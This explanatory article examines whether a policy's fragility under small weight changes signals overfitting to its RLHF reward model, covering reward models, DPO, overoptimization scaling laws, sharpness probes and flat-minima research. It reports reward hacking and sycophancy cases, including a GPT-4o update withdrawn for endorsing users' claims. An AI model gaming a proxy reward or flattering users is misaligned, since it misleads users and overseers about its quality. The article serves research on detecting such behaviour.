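# Sensitivity to small weight perturbations as a warning sign of reward model overfitting

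## Reward models, overoptimization and the proposed warning sign

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model that trains against it for long enough can keep raising its score while its answers get worse. This decline can't be detected from the score alone, but some researchers suspect that it can be detected from the language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They think that a model that has come to exploit its reward model's mistakes tends to be fragile, meaning that a slight change to its weights harms its performance more than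 it would harm a sound model's.

### How developers build and use a reward model

The standard recipe, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. For each prompt x this model produces two responses, and a human labeller picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, researchers assume that every response y has some reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people choose one response over the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons:

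P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3.

The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change it, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

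The language model now becomes the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, here responses. Training pushes the policy π to maximize

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses: it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model found unlikely. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses that the starting model produced, and its scores may be badly off for responses very unlike those.

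On paper this objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round. If every reward implies a best policy, then every policy implies a reward, namely λ log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), therefore skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to the labelled pairs, by minimizing the average of

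−log σ(λ log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − λ log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)])

Rewards do not have to come from human comparisons. In mathematics, a simple rule can check the final answer, or another language model can act as judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls all of these proxy rewards, because each stands in for a true reward, the quality that people want but that training cannot access directly.

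### Overoptimization

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and reward models offer many examples. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so policy training then optimized for apologies. A larger case became public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it three days later because the model would endorse nearly anything a user said. According to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards. Offline benchmark results were good and users in trials preferred the new version, although expert testers reported that something felt off.

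To measure this effect, researchers need a true reward that they can query thousands of times, and human labels cost too much for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion weights, a method that later experiments have copied. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy alone and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. They used two optimization methods. One was reinforcement learning, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged.

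The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with α and β constants that depend on the setup. (The formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.) A little calculus puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score is back where it began at about 2.7 times that distance. The size of the proxy model hardly affected α but did affect β, and larger proxies let the policy travel further before the turn.

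In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not raise it at a given KL distance. The effect was much like stopping training sooner, though the result may be sensitive to training settings. KL distance is also an unreliable measure of damage. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n sampling does for a similar effect, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL. The experiments probably understate the problem, too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) point out in the conference version of the paper that the design captures the mismatch between proxy and gold labels but not the further mismatch between labels and what people intend.

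DPO also leads to overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of KL constraint. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. When the constraint was loose, the best checkpoint often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula also fit these curves.

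Training the reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget, where M is the number of comparisons. They selected and reweighted sampled responses rather than training policies, so the law remains untested for full reinforcement learning. If it carries over, the KL at which gold reward peaks would grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

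An imperfect proxy need not produce a peak at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the plainest counterexample: a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is numerically wrong everywhere and still ranks every response correctly. Independent Gaussian noise is also fairly harmless. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals a normally distributed gold score plus such noise, the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, only more slowly than the proxy suggests. A fall requires something worse, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies the dangerous error as a bad response whose proxy reward exceeds that of the truly best one. A worked example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has exactly this structure. The proxy there is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature:

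| Response | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The starting policy rarely produces C, so the proxy looks sound on ordinary samples, where it correctly ranks A above B. The exact solution multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ). Mild optimization therefore mostly moves probability from B to A, and true quality rises. If C starts out a hundred times rarer than A and leads it by 0.02 on the proxy, it overtakes A only when λ drops below about 0.004. As λ falls further, the policy concentrates on C and average quality falls towards 0.4. This reproduces the rise and fall of the gold score with a fixed proxy.

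### Three failures that share the name overfitting

Researchers use the word overfitting for several failures in this pipeline, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

Overfitting to preference data happens inside the reward model, before any policy trains against it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, note that a reward model's error on held-out comparisons can start to rise after one pass through the training data. They explain how with a toy example of three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare option one with option two a thousand times, and with option three once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours option three. If it does, the best-fitting reward puts option three infinitely far above option one, and a policy that maximizes this reward chooses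 option three, whose true reward is 0.

Prompt overfitting is a problem with the policy, which earns a high proxy reward on its training prompts and a lower one on new prompts of the same kind. It can happen even with a flawless reward model.

In overoptimization, the policy scores just as well on new prompts as on old ones, but its answers are poor on both because it has found responses that the proxy overrates. Lambert describes this as a problem of measurement rather than of generalization. Held-out prompts cannot reveal it, since the same faulty proxy scores the answers. Lambert also describes a partial check from Anthropic that involves splitting the preference data in half, training a reward model on each half, training the policy against one and watching its score on the other. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of one half of the data. The check would miss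 errors common to both halves, such as a general preference among labellers for long answers.

One of these failures can cause another, as in the three-option example, where overfitting to preference data led directly to a bad policy. They still need to be distinguished because the known benefits of flatness don't apply to all of them. A flat minimum is a solution around which the loss rises only slowly as the weights change. Many studies of supervised learning connect flat minima with better generalization, meaning a smaller gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on fresh examples from the same source. This result concerns preference-data overfitting when applied to the reward model's weights, and prompt overfitting when applied to the policy's weights. Ackermann and colleagues draw the second parallel themselves, reasoning that flatness should keep the proxy score on test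 prompts close to the proxy score on training prompts. Neither score includes the true reward, so anyone who wants to use fragility to detect overoptimization needs a separate reason to think that a proxy's mistakes form sharp peaks and its correct judgements broad ones.

### The hypothesis

A forum post, *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, starts from the intuition that a policy that games its reward has entered a sharp region, where it scores much better than similar policies. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking, behaviour that earns proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors, often corresponds to sharp optima of the proxy. A testable version of the hypothesis is that, among trained models with equal proxy reward, those that lose more of it under a small weight change are more likely to have low true reward.

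Suppose two policies earn the same average proxy reward, and we move the weights of each by the same small amount and measure how far the score drops. There are several ways to choose the direction and size of the move. The hypothesis is that the policy with the smaller drop is less likely to have overfit the reward model.

The condition of equal proxy reward matters because the proxy reward, the distance from the starting model and possibly the sharpness all change together over a training run. A late checkpoint that is both more fragile and worse than an early one might only confirm that long training does harm, which the gold-model curves already show. A useful signal has to add something to what the proxy score and the length of training already tell a developer. The claim is also statistical, so a few sharp but good models would not refute it. It concerns only detection, and does not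 address whether making a policy flatter would improve its true reward.

The signal is attractive because measuring it requires no new human labels. A developer perturbs the policy's weights, generates responses to existing prompts and scores them with the same proxy as before. Other easily computed signals are weak. For DPO and a related method, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the accuracy of a model's implicit reward on the preference pairs and the quality of its summaries. The training loss was no better a guide. KL divergence is easy to track, but Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that it treats every shift in the policy alike, so a shift towards flattery can increase KL no more than a real improvement does. Their survey lists thirteen approaches to detection, including stress tests of the reward model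 and probes of the policy's internal activations, but none measures how a policy responds to changes in its own weights.

Checking whether the signal works takes more resources than using it, because the check requires a true reward for comparison, either from human judges or from a gold reward model.

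## How sensitivity to weight changes is measured

Let J(w) be the average proxy reward that a policy with weights w earns on a fixed set of prompts. Most tests of fragility add a change ε to the weights and record the drop J(w) − J(w + ε), while others estimate the drop from the derivatives of J. The tests differ mainly in which changes they consider, and that choice can change which of two policies looks more fragile. Most tests come from supervised learning, where researchers track a rise in loss instead of a drop in reward, but the formulas are the same apart from the sign.

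### What a small change costs

For small ε, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

J(w + ε) ≈ J(w) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

Here g is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives of J, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At a maximum, the gradient is zero and J curves downwards or stays level in every direction. We define C = −H so that larger values mean steeper falls. The drop in J is then about ½ εᵀCε.

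Now let ε be Gaussian noise, with each εᵢ drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Written out, εᵀCε is the sum of Cᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ over all pairs of weights. Because the draws are independent, εᵢεⱼ averages zero for two different weights and σ² when i = j. Only the diagonal entries of C survive:

expected drop ≈ ½σ²(C₁₁ + C₂₂ + …) = ½σ² tr(C)

The trace, tr(C), also equals the sum of C's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The worst step of length ρ lies along the most curved of these directions and raises the loss by about ½ρ²λmax(C), where λmax(C) is the largest eigenvalue.

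The average drop under random noise and the worst-case drop can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. For example, a model with 1,000 weights might have two maxima, A and B. A has a curvature of 0.1 in every direction, while B has a curvature of 50 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 999. The traces are 100 and 59.99, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the objective by an average of 0.50 at A and only 0.30 at B. The worst step of length 0.1 lowers it by 0.0005 at A and 0.25 at B, so B is 500 times as sensitive by the worst-case measure.

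Noise of 0.1 per weight has a total length of about 0.1 × √1000, or 3.2, which is much larger than a step of length 0.1. But this difference in size does not explain the reversal, because A still looks more fragile when a step of length 0.1 is taken in a random direction. Such a step would raise the loss by an average of 0.0005 for A and 0.0003 for B.

The table gives the results for six common probes.

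| Probe | Formula | Maximum A | Maximum B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average drop under noise, σ = 0.1 | E[J(w) − J(w + ε)] | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Largest drop among 32 noise draws, σ = 0.1 | maxᵢ [J(w) − J(w + εᵢ)] | typically 0.55 | typically 1.4 |
| Largest drop within radius ρ = 0.1 | max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of J(w) − J(w + ε) | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | λmax(C) | 0.1 | 50 |
| Hessian trace | tr(C) | 100 | 59.99 |
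| Gradient norm | ‖∇J(w)‖ | 0 | 0 |

All six could arguably be called sharpness. For example, *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* and *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) both use the most curved direction, and the second paper warns that definitions vary between papers.

### Cost and failure of each probe

Average loss under noise is the easiest to measure because it requires no derivatives. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes a typical protocol, with five draws of noise at each of seven scales from 0.0005 to 0.05. Five draws would not be enough to separate A from B, because the gap between them is 0.20 and the mean of five draws for B has a standard error of 0.16. Single draws for B have a standard deviation of about 0.35 because most of its average drop comes from one direction. *Beyond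 Perplexity* (2026) therefore reports both the average loss and how much the loss varies across random directions.

In one of their reward-training experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used the largest drop among 32 sampled perturbations. Taking the maximum gives more weight to rare bad directions, which is why B looks more fragile in the table even though the noise is the same. The result depends on the number of draws, because extra draws can raise the maximum but never lower it. Taking the maximum also makes measurement error look like sharpness. Suppose a policy is perfectly flat, individual responses have rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and a tester scores 256 responses per perturbation. Each average then has a standard error of about 0.06, and the largest of 32 apparent drops will be about 0.13 even if the tester knows the unperturbed score exactly.

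Random draws are also poor at finding the worst direction. In a model with n weights, a random step puts on average only 1/n of its squared length into any one direction, and n is in the billions for many language models. Finding the largest drop in the score within a radius therefore takes a search. A common shortcut is to take one step of length ρ along the gradient, in the direction that worsens the score. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) traces this shortcut to an earlier training method called sharpness-aware minimization. At an exact maximum of the score, the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Projected gradient ascent takes several such steps and pulls the weights back whenever they leave the allowed region. It can still miss the worst point, as *No Free Efficiency* (2026) acknowledges about its own measurements.

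The shape of the region also affects the measurement. *No Free Efficiency* applies its radius separately to each parameter tensor (an array of weights) rather than to the whole model. With 100 tensors, the weights can move ten times as far in total as they could under a single radius of the same size.

Ackermann and colleagues define flatness by the worst drop within a radius. A reward maximum is flat, with parameters E and L, if no weight change of length E or less lowers the average proxy reward by more than L. Their theory uses this definition, but their experiment samples perturbations. Sampling can only disprove flatness, by finding a change within that length that lowers the average proxy reward by more than L.

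Computing the top eigenvalue of the Hessian avoids random search but requires second derivatives. The full Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries, so researchers never write it out. Instead, they use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the direction whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that this is hard with language models because fast attention code such as Flash Attention usually lacks second derivatives, and the solver can take hundreds of iterations and may not converge. Most earlier studies therefore stopped at around 10 million weights.

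Kalra and colleagues instead measure critical sharpness, which takes less compute. They find the smallest step size η at which moving the weights in the direction of the next training update raises the loss, and report 2/η. This usually takes five or six forward passes (runs of the model without derivatives). If the loss is quadratic and training uses plain gradient descent, critical sharpness cannot exceed the top eigenvalue, and it can be far below it when the update points away from the most curved direction. They tracked it in models of up to 7 billion weights, but for next-word prediction rather than reward.

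Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of C from its products with random vectors v. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vᵀCv is tr(C), because the cross terms again average to zero. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use a version that needs no second derivatives. It divides the average rise in loss under noise by the noise variance σ², and the result approaches half the trace as σ shrinks. The trace adds up curvatures of both signs, so away from a maximum, upward curvature in one direction can offset downward curvature in another.

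The gradient norm takes the least extra computation because training already computes the gradient, but it is the least direct measure of sensitivity. It is zero at an exact maximum, however sharp, as with A and B. If the weights are a small displacement d away from the maximum, the gradient is about −Cd, so its length depends on both the curvature and the distance from the maximum. Sampling error also tends to increase the measured norm, because the squared length of a noisy gradient estimate is on average larger than that of the true gradient.

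The gradient norm is useful mainly because a training algorithm can penalize it. The gradient of ‖∇J‖² is 2H∇J, and Ackermann and colleagues approximate the product H∇J with two ordinary gradients:

H∇J ≈ [∇J(w + η∇J) − ∇J(w)]/η

where η is a small number.

### Complications with reward-trained policies

A policy rarely sits at an exact maximum of its proxy reward. Developers may stop training early, and a KL penalty leaves the policy where the gradients of the proxy reward and the penalty balance, so the proxy reward still has a nonzero gradient g. The worst weight change of length ρ then lowers the proxy reward by roughly ρ‖g‖ even without curvature, and some random changes raise it. A policy might therefore look fragile in a worst-case test only because its penalty was strong.

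Averaging over Gaussian noise cancels the effect of the slope, since uphill and downhill changes are equally likely, but with few draws the cancellation is only approximate. Testing each change with both signs makes it exact. *Beyond Perplexity* averages over both signs. Cheng and colleagues do the same in their noise-based version of the top eigenvalue, which uses J(w + ε) + J(w − ε) − 2J(w), with the sign flipped for losses.

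Measuring sensitivity also takes more computation than in supervised learning. A supervised loss can be recomputed on the same examples, but a perturbed policy has to generate new responses. Rescoring the old responses would leave the average reward unchanged, so every policy would look flat. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, generating a batch of responses took 7.4 seconds on eight processors, compared with 0.06 seconds for an ordinary training update. Generating one batch for each of 32 perturbations would therefore take about four minutes.

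With importance sampling, the tester may be able to reuse the old responses instead of generating new ones. Each response's reward is multiplied by the response's probability under the perturbed policy divided by its probability under the original. Ackermann and colleagues found that these ratios ranged from about 0.6 to 1.4 for the small shifts in their gradient method. With larger changes, a few responses would dominate the average, and the tester would have to generate new ones.

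### The rescaling objection

Different weights can produce identical behaviour, which undermines every probe in the table. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argued this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks of rectifier units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If we multiply all the weights going into such a unit by 10 and divide those coming out of it by 10, the network computes the same function, but its gradient and Hessian change.

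Networks that compute the same function can differ in their sensitivity to weight changes, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output equals the input, so the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss and compute the same function. Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1. Its trace is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). One eigenvalue is zero because the loss stays at zero along the curve of equivalent weights, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight raises the loss by an average of about 0.01 at the first point and 0.50 at the second.

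The gradient norm has the same defect. When the product w₁w₂ differs from its target by r, the squared gradient norm is r²(w₁² + w₂²), which can change even when the product, and so r, stays the same. *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) illustrates this with the same two-weight network.

Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a rectifier network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into another that computes the same function but has an arbitrarily large top Hessian eigenvalue. So high sensitivity cannot by itself show that anything is wrong with what a model does. This is a bigger problem when comparing models trained separately or with different architectures than when comparing two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run. The checkpoints started from the same weights and have usually not moved far from them, so drastic rescaling between them is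 unlikely.

One remedy is to make the noise proportional to each weight, so that εᵢ = σ|wᵢ|zᵢ, with zᵢ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At (10, 0.1), this moves the first weight ten times as far as at (1, 1), and the second a tenth as far. The expected rise in loss becomes ½σ²(w₁²w₂² + w₂²w₁²), which is σ² at both points. Cheng and colleagues apply the same correction to the Hessian by multiplying the entry for each pair of weights by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the example, every entry of the corrected matrix is 1 at both points, so the trace and top eigenvalue also match.

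Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced, does this for the worst case. It is the largest rise in loss over all changes that satisfy

√[(ε₁/|w₁|)² + (ε₂/|w₂|)² + …] ≤ ρ

Kwon and colleagues prove that the rescaling Dinh and colleagues describe leaves this quantity unchanged. Dividing by the size of a whole layer would not ensure this, because units within a layer can be rescaled separately. But when changes are relative to each weight's size, a weight near zero hardly moves, however much the model depends on it. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each |wᵢ| for numerical stability, which lets such weights move but makes the invariance only approximate.

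Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have further symmetries that relative noise does not handle. In their attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on other words, a query matrix and a key matrix affect the result only through their product. Da Silva and colleagues point out that one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the key matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists a similar symmetry for the value and output matrices of each attention head.

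For example, suppose the query and key weights are both (1, 0), and the loss is half the squared error of their dot product, which should be 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the dot product at 1. For small σ, relative noise raises the loss by σ² before the rotation and by half as much after it, while plain noise raises it by σ² both times. Rotation therefore changes the sensitivity measured with relative noise but not with plain noise, and the reverse is true of rescaling.

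Da Silva and colleagues propose geodesic sharpness, which treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point and searches the resulting curved space for the small step that increases the loss most. They derive ordinary adaptive sharpness as a first approximation to this measure. The method accounts for the symmetries that its user builds in, and in practice the user has to approximate the curved paths.

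Dinh and colleagues suggest a more general solution when they remark that the real aim of controlling a step in weight space is to control the change in behaviour. A tester could choose the noise level separately for each policy, so that every perturbed policy has the same KL divergence from its original. But if an overoptimized policy is fragile because small weight changes greatly alter what it writes, equalizing the change in behaviour would remove that evidence, and the test would only measure how much reward the policy loses for a given change in its responses.

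### What a tester has to report

Two fragility scores are comparable only if they were measured in the same way, including which layers were perturbed. In their gradient method, Ackermann and colleagues perturb the transformer blocks but not the output layer or the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. They suspect that changes to the embeddings have an outsized effect. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* tested changes to all layers and to the last layer alone, and policies that exploited their reward stood out much more clearly in the last-layer test.

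The scale of the noise, and whether it is absolute or relative to the weights, matter at least as much. In the same forum post, exploitative and honest policies had similar curvature close to their trained weights and differed only at larger steps, so a test at one small scale would have missed the difference. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that, in image classifiers, the size of the perturbation usually mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. At large scales the second-order formulas no longer hold, so the results describe the wider region around a solution rather than its curvature. It is safer to report sensitivity at several scales than at only one.

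A tester also has to report the number of perturbations and the number of responses per perturbation, because both affect the error. Using the same prompts for the original and perturbed policies removes some of the noise.

The hypothesis concerns the proxy reward, but a drop in proxy reward might only mean that the noise has damaged the policy's grammar. Measuring general ability on the same perturbed weights, for example with a benchmark unrelated to the reward, helps to distinguish general damage from a loss specific to the proxy reward. If a gold reward model is available and a small weight change lowers the proxy reward but raises the gold reward, the policy has probably lost some of its ability to exploit the proxy.

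Finally, a drop in reward is hard to interpret without knowing the reward's range. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies the drop, the trace and the top eigenvalue by 10, and the squared gradient norm by 100, without changing which responses score best. Dinh and colleagues' version of worst-case sharpness divides the rise in loss by one plus the loss, which works because their losses are never negative. Rewards can be negative, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a tester needs a different divisor. The policy's gain in proxy reward since the start of training is a natural choice, as long as it is not close to zero.

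The sharpness experiment in *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* used two rewards with very different scales. The exploitable reward had no upper limit and rose by 1 every time the policy wrote a bonus word, while the honest reward usually stayed between −0.5 and 0.5. A drop from 20 to 10 is forty times as large as a drop from 0.5 to 0.25, but if both policies started training at zero, each has lost half of its gain. The post also plots a training objective whose values are not comparable between runs, according to a footnote. Plotting the average reward would avoid that problem.

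## What flatness does and does not predict in supervised learning

The idea that a solution sensitive to small weight changes is a poor one comes from supervised learning, where researchers have debated since the 1990s whether networks at flat minima make better predictions on new data. Early evidence suggested that they do, but later tests found settings where flatness doesn't predict performance on new data and others where flatter models perform worse.

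### The case for flat minima

In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for flat minima by counting the bits needed to describe a network. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If the network still works when that weight is off by up to 0.1, it is enough to record which of ten intervals the weight falls in, which takes about 3.3 bits. If the tolerance is only 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals and the weight takes about 10 bits. A network with 1,000 such weights needs about 3,300 bits in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Few networks have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit the training data by luck. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for each weight.

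Research on batch size supported the idea that flatter solutions generalize better. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and practitioners had noticed that larger batches led to worse test accuracy. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks, five on images and one on speech, with batches of 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. Both batch sizes gave training accuracies of at least 98%, but the large batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The researchers measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest training loss. The large-batch solutions were 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones.

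Some details of this experiment make it a poor model for overoptimization. Test accuracy levelled off without later declining, and Keskar and colleagues stress that stopping earlier would not have helped. The loss around the large-batch solutions also rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. Remedies such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) narrowed the accuracy gap, but the minima remained fairly sharp.

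A batch of one tenth of the data allows only ten weight updates per pass. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) tried to close the generalization gap between large-batch and small-batch training by training for longer. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), attributes the gap to the small number of updates rather than the batch size itself, and reports that it disappears when that number is adjusted. This does not refute the link between sharpness and poor generalization, but it shows how one training setting can change both.

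PAC-Bayes bounds give flatness a firmer basis. Pick a reference point w₀ and a noise level σ before seeing the data, train the network to weights w, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and there are m independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

average test error under noise ≤ average training error under noise + √[(‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)]

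Suppose m is 50,000, δ is 0.05 and the weights end up at a distance of 20 from w₀. The square root is then 0.45 for σ = 0.1 and 0.22 for σ = 0.2. In a flat network, the larger noise hardly increases the training error, so the network gets the better guarantee. In a sharp network, the larger noise raises the first term, which may cancel the gain.

In practice these guarantees are usually too loose to be useful. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, observed that almost all existing bounds were vacuous for the networks people train, meaning they guaranteed only an error below some figure like 100%. A bound can also show that a flat network will do well on new data, but a sharp network may do just as well without any guarantee. Using sharpness as a warning sign requires the opposite inference, that a sharp network will do badly.

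### Training for flatness

If flat minima are better, training could aim for them directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, derived a related bound that replaces the average training loss under noise with the highest training loss within a radius ρ of the weights. Their method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), tries to make this highest loss as low as possible. SAM replaces the exact search with the single gradient step described earlier, so each update goes as follows:

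1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, this is the worst point within the radius.
3. Compute the gradient at this worse point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step, using the gradient from the worse point.

Training with SAM takes roughly twice as much computation because each update requires two gradient calculations. In the earlier two-weight network, the highest loss within a distance of ρ = 0.1 is about 0.01 around (1, 1) and 0.50 around (10, 0.1), so SAM favours (1, 1) although the two points are equivalent.

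In tests on image classification, Foret and colleagues let ordinary training make up to twice as many passes through the data to make up for SAM's extra computation. SAM still cut one network's error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 2.2% to 1.6%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it cut a 152-layer network's best error from 20.3% to 18.4%. Extending ordinary training of that network from 200 passes to 400 raised its error from 20.3% to 20.9%, while its error with SAM stayed about the same. SAM also reduced the top Hessian eigenvalue of another network from about 24 to 1.

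This is good evidence for SAM as a training method but weaker evidence for sharpness as a diagnostic, because SAM alters training throughout and may help for reasons other than the flatness of the final solution. To test whether measured sharpness predicts anything, researchers have to train many networks and compare them.

### Large tests of the correlation

Jiang and colleagues looked for quantities that predict the generalization gap (test error minus training error) without using test data. They varied seven training settings, including learning rate, depth and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Using three values for each setting, they trained 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second image dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, so differences in training performance could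 explain little of the variation in the gap. Stopping at the same loss resembles the condition of equal proxy reward in the fragility hypothesis.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" compared over 40 measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The sharpness measures are based on the smallest weight change that raises the training error to 10%. The table shows the correlation across all networks and the average correlation when only one setting varies.

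| Measure | All networks | Only learning rate varies | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case, relative to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Worst case, plain | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Average case, relative to each weight's size | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Average case, plain | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 |

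Sharpness did better overall than any other family of measures. The best measure had a correlation of 0.48, which means it ordered about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. Worst-case measures also beat average-case ones, which can be estimated with a few draws of random noise. But for networks that differed only in dropout, three of the four sharpness measures tended to rank them in the wrong order.

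*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objected that averages like these hide failures. It analyzed 24 measures from the same study, and each had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization.

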